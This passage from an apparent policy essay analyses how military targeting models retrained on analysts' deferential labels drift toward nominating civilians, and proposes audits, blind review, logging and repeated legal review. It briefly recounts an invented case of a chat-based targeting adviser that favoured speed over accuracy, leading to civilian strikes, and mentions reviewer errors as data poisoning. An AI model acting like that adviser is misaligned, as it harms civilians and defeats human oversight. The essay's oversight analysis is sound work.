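Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, that commanders may come to act on "perceived effectiveness as defined by model coherence, versus ground truth". They give no measurements, but the arithmetic above is a simple case of what they describe. A useful check needs information that did not pass through the model.

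### A test set that never changes

Before the first deployment, developers can set aside cases with independent labels, keep them out of all training, and run every model on them. If the first model nominated 5 per cent of the farm workers in the set and the fourth nominates 15 per cent, developers see the increase before anyone uses the fourth. Most of the work comes at the start, when people who have seen no model's score must establish who each person in the set was.

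The test has to use the threshold analysts will use. A test of how well the model ranks people can miss erosion, as it did in Adam and colleagues' hospital simulations.

A fixed test set can show that a model has forgotten something, but not that conditions have changed, as when fighters give up their phones or displaced families move into the district. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system in another, and a set from the first year of a war could be just as unsuitable by the fourth. Developers can add a fresh set each year and report results on the old and new sets separately. The labels also have to be right. If they are based on the assumption that men of a certain age are fighters, a model that repeats the assumption will pass the test.

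### Error rates for small groups

A single error rate for the whole test set would hide most of the loss of accuracy on rescue workers or medics, so developers need a separate rate for each group and enough people in each group to detect a change.

Suppose the first model wrongly nominates 10 per cent of rescue workers and a later one wrongly nominates 20 per cent. With 20 rescue workers in the test set, developers should expect about two wrong nominations from the first model and four from the later one. If they treat four or more as a warning, they will miss the doubling 41 per cent of the time, and when the rate has not changed they will get a false alarm 13 per cent of the time. A standard comparison of two separate samples needs about 200 rescue workers in each to detect the doubling four times in five, with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per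 cent takes about 3,800 in each.

The invented district has only 20 rescue workers, so developers would have to pool ten districts to detect even the doubling. Running both models on the same people makes the test more sensitive, because the comparison then depends only on the people the models classify differently. In the best case, where the later model makes all of the earlier model's mistakes plus new ones, about 80 people are enough.

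Protected staff are at least easier to label than fighters, since hospitals and aid organisations know who works for them. However, these organisations may be unwilling to give an armed force their staff lists. The test also has to include typical members of each group, because a group can lose them while its count stays steady. Checking them separately roughly doubles the number of people needed.

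### People the model passed over

A test set can include only the kinds of fighter its designers thought of. Reviewing a random sample of the people the model did not nominate can turn up other kinds, and it is the most direct remedy for selective labels.

In the district, 100 fighters are hidden among the 9,800 people below the threshold. A random sample of 100 people has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, from which developers could estimate that the system had missed between 40 and 160. This estimate is crude, but without the sample the records would contain no missed fighters. Developers can learn more from the same effort by reviewing, say, half of the people just below the threshold and one in twenty of the rest. They know each person's chance of review, so they can weight the results correctly. The extra reviews near the threshold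 also supply useful training examples.

At an hour per person, 1,000 reviews would take six analysts about a month. The reviews would also burden people whom nobody suspects with close scrutiny. A fighter who leaves no trace in the intelligence will look like a civilian to the reviewer too.

### Blind review

In blind review, a second analyst judges the same person from the underlying intelligence without seeing the score or the first verdict. This both detects and measures automation bias. If analysts approve 82 per cent of a group when they see the score and 23 per cent when they don't, the difference is the effect of the score. Resubmitting a few old cases with a different score displayed would measure this effect in individual analysts, provided someone ensures that the altered cases are not acted on.

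Blind review takes at least as much analyst time as the original review. It also isn't fully blind if every case is a nomination, because the reviewer then knows that the model scored the person highly. Mixing in people from the random sample solves this. Blind review can't remove a mistake that both analysts share, such as the belief that prepaid phones are suspicious.

### How many audited labels a loop needs

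Labels from these reviews can go into the training data as well as into reports. Suppose that in each round a share w of the group's labels comes from an audit that is independent of the score and always correct. The rest come from ordinary analysts with b at 0.9, and developers discard the old data. If the current score is s, the next one is

(1 − w)(0.23 + 0.72s) + 0.2w

It settles at (0.23 − 0.03w) / (0.28 + 0.72w). The table also gives the result for analysts with b at 0.5.

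| Audited share of labels, w | Score settles near, b = 0.5 | Score settles near, b = 0.9 | Civilians that ordinary analysts then approve, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 35% |

With a nomination threshold of 0.5, the group drops off the list only if w is above about 0.23. Even at w = 0.25, a group that has already reached 0.82 takes five rounds to fall below the threshold, and analysts keep approving nominations of its civilians in the meantime.

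Finding the problem takes much less work than fixing it. If auditors checked ten people from the group once its score had settled at 0.82, they would find that the ordinary analysts had approved about eight of them, but the chance that six or more were real targets is below 1 per cent.

An armed force that can audit only 5 per cent of its labels could count each audited label about six times in training, which would raise the effective share of audited labels to 23 per cent. But with 100 nominees from the group in a round, the correction would depend on five audited people, and in a third of rounds none of the five would be a real target. The score would therefore vary widely from one model to the next.

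Blind reviewers who make occasional mistakes are nearly as good as perfect ones, but reviewers who share a strong prejudice help little. If blind reviewers wrongly approve 5 per cent of civilians, the required share rises only from 23 to 25 per cent. If they wrongly approve 30 per cent out of habit, it rises to 56 per cent, and the score can never fall below 0.43.

### Records of influence and review times

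None of this works unless developers know which labels the model influenced. For each label, they would need to store the model's version, its score, whether the analyst saw that score, and the verdict, including rejections. Adam and colleagues found that searching for contaminated labels afterwards is a poor substitute.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that defence contracts should require a documented chain of custody for training data and tamper-proof logs of sensor and model inputs. The article is about attacks on friendly forces, such as the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 and killed its two crew, but the same logs could also be used to trace a mistaken label about a civilian. The logs would contain suspects' names and the evidence against them, so they would need strong protection. They would also miss a model's indirect influence,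 for example when an analyst relies on a report based on the model's detection.

The article also recommends giving commanders clear authority to switch off a misbehaving model in the field and return to manual work. Returning to an earlier model would help less. In the approval example, a group restored to its original score of 0.6 starts climbing towards 0.82 again in the next round, because the analysts still defer to the score. If developers accumulate their data, the contaminated labels also go into the next training set, unless the records allow someone to remove them.

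Review times are the easiest signal to collect. Carley and Price (2021), in *Analyzing a human-in-the-loop's decisions for the detection of data poisoning*, propose tracking how long a reviewer takes over each kind of object and how consistent the answers are. They count a reviewer's errors, deliberate or not, as a form of data poisoning. They worked with a public set of flower photographs, and reviewing those is very different from deciding whether someone is a farm worker or a fighter.

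Review times would reveal an analyst who approves a name every 20 seconds, but not one who reads the file for ten minutes and then accepts the score anyway. Some fast verdicts are also sound, since some targets, such as tanks, are easy to recognise. A rule that dropped every quick label would mainly remove the easy cases, and analysts who knew about it could wait before clicking.

### Evidence from after the strike

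A strike produces new evidence about the person or object it hit. Relatives, hospital staff or an armed group's own death notices may establish who someone was without relying on the model, which would give the audit the kind of independent label it needs.

Much depends on where assessors get their information. Annett and Giordano point out that staff see the effects on the ground through the same data systems that informed the decision, so they infer the outcome instead of observing it. Suppose a model flagged a man because his phone was in contact with known fighters, and the phone goes silent after the strike. An assessor might record a success, but a farm worker's phone would have gone silent too. Because the silence is equally likely in both cases, the chance that the man was a fighter stays at one in five, the figure for the group in the example. Now suppose, again with invented figures,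 that the armed group publishes death notices for 60 per cent of its fighters and, by mistake, for 2 per cent of civilians. A notice would raise the chance to 88 per cent, and the absence of one would lower it to 9 per cent.

Assessments that confirm every strike do active harm if developers treat them as audited labels. If these assessments supply a fifth of the group's labels and ordinary analysts with b at 0.9 supply the rest, the score settles at 0.91. A correct audit of the same size brings it down to 0.53.

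Even good assessments cover only people whom the model nominated, an analyst approved and someone then attacked. They also come late. The US military took 19 days to withdraw its account of the Kabul strike, and a unit that retrained daily would have built 19 models by then. Human Rights Watch says that bad inferences may be invisible both when the system is used and in later reports. Developers could wait some weeks before training on labels from strikes and let outside investigations change them, but the model would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

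### US rules on updated models

NGA, which runs Maven's vision models, has a programme to accredit models that analyse imagery. According to MeriTalk (2025), the agency has written evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a form that describes a model. By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them in Maven. MeriTalk does not mention re-accreditation after retraining. Without it, an accreditation soon describes a model no longer in use, especially where troops can build new models in days.

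The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After a system's initial operational testing, any further change, presumably including retraining, must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive's closest provision to a rule about feedback loops applies to autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before these are fielded, reviewers must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way forces use the system.

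Most targeting loops probably fall outside the directive's strictest parts. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ substantially from the approved version, but semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator selects the targets, are exempt from that review. The directive covers only weapon systems. That includes software that cues targets to an operator inside a weapon system, but may well not include a separate program that ranks people for analysts.

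Where the senior review does apply, it is fairly well suited to catching slow drift, because it compares the current model with the version officials approved, not with last month's model. In the approval example, no single round moves the score by more than about six points, but the total rise is 22 points, which someone still has to measure.

The directive's idea of failure fits these loops less well. Its safeguards are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A commander who approves a mistaken nomination does intend to strike that person, so a rise in such mistakes might not count as a system fault.

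The text may soon change. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and named targeting recommendations alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software-run chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Programs like the Maven Smart System would then fall under the retesting rule, but they would still not need the senior review as long as an operator picks the targets.

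NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires rigorous testing of weapons that use AI but leaves the methods to the Pentagon's AI office and its testing officials. It also requires testing whether algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Fast retraining helps correct mistakes, but it can spread them just as quickly if the new data are contaminated.

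### Repeated legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews when the armed forces acquire or modify the weapons it covers. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, explains that states often treat the review as a single step just before adoption. Others review at each stage of development, and Belgium re-evaluates a weapon when relevant new information appears. Kwik assumes that decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare, but lawyers still dispute this.

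Retraining makes it hard to say when a new review is due, because the model changes gradually while the equipment looks the same. Some writers fear that continuous learning would invalidate a review as soon as the system was in use. Kwik accepts the underlying worry but thinks this fear is often overstated, since adjusting individual weights does not fundamentally alter a model's behaviour. One option is to freeze the model after the review, which makes it more predictable but less able to adapt to a changing enemy. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a frozen model still did better than one updated on contaminated labels.

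Kwik proposes iterative assessment, which combines repeated reviews with a continuing process in which forces report failures during deployment, analyse them and adapt. He presents it as best practice, not binding law. In one of his invented cases, a chat-based targeting adviser performed well in tests. Under pressure, officers phrased their questions urgently, and the system responded by favouring speed over accuracy. After a month, a report by a non-governmental organisation revealed that many of the approved targets had been civilians.

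In that story the warning comes from outside, and a retraining loop would also need an outside warning. Iterative assessment depends on discovering failures, but analysts who defer to the system approve its mistakes, which are then recorded as successes. The assessment would work much better if it used results from random and blind reviews.

Kwik accepts that some first accidents are unavoidable and focuses on preventing repeats. Human Rights Watch objects to learning from accidents that involve real people, and says that withdrawing a prematurely fielded system is not a sufficient safeguard. It wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put protections in place. The objection is strongest for the first model, which developers can test before deployment. For later models, even thorough early testing can't show how analysts will behave after months of nominations,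 so some monitoring during use is necessary if the system is used at all.

A state could also base the timing of new legal reviews on measured errors instead of changes in the software. It might require a review whenever a model wrongly nominates significantly more medics, aid workers or rescue workers in a fixed test set than the version the lawyers last reviewed did.
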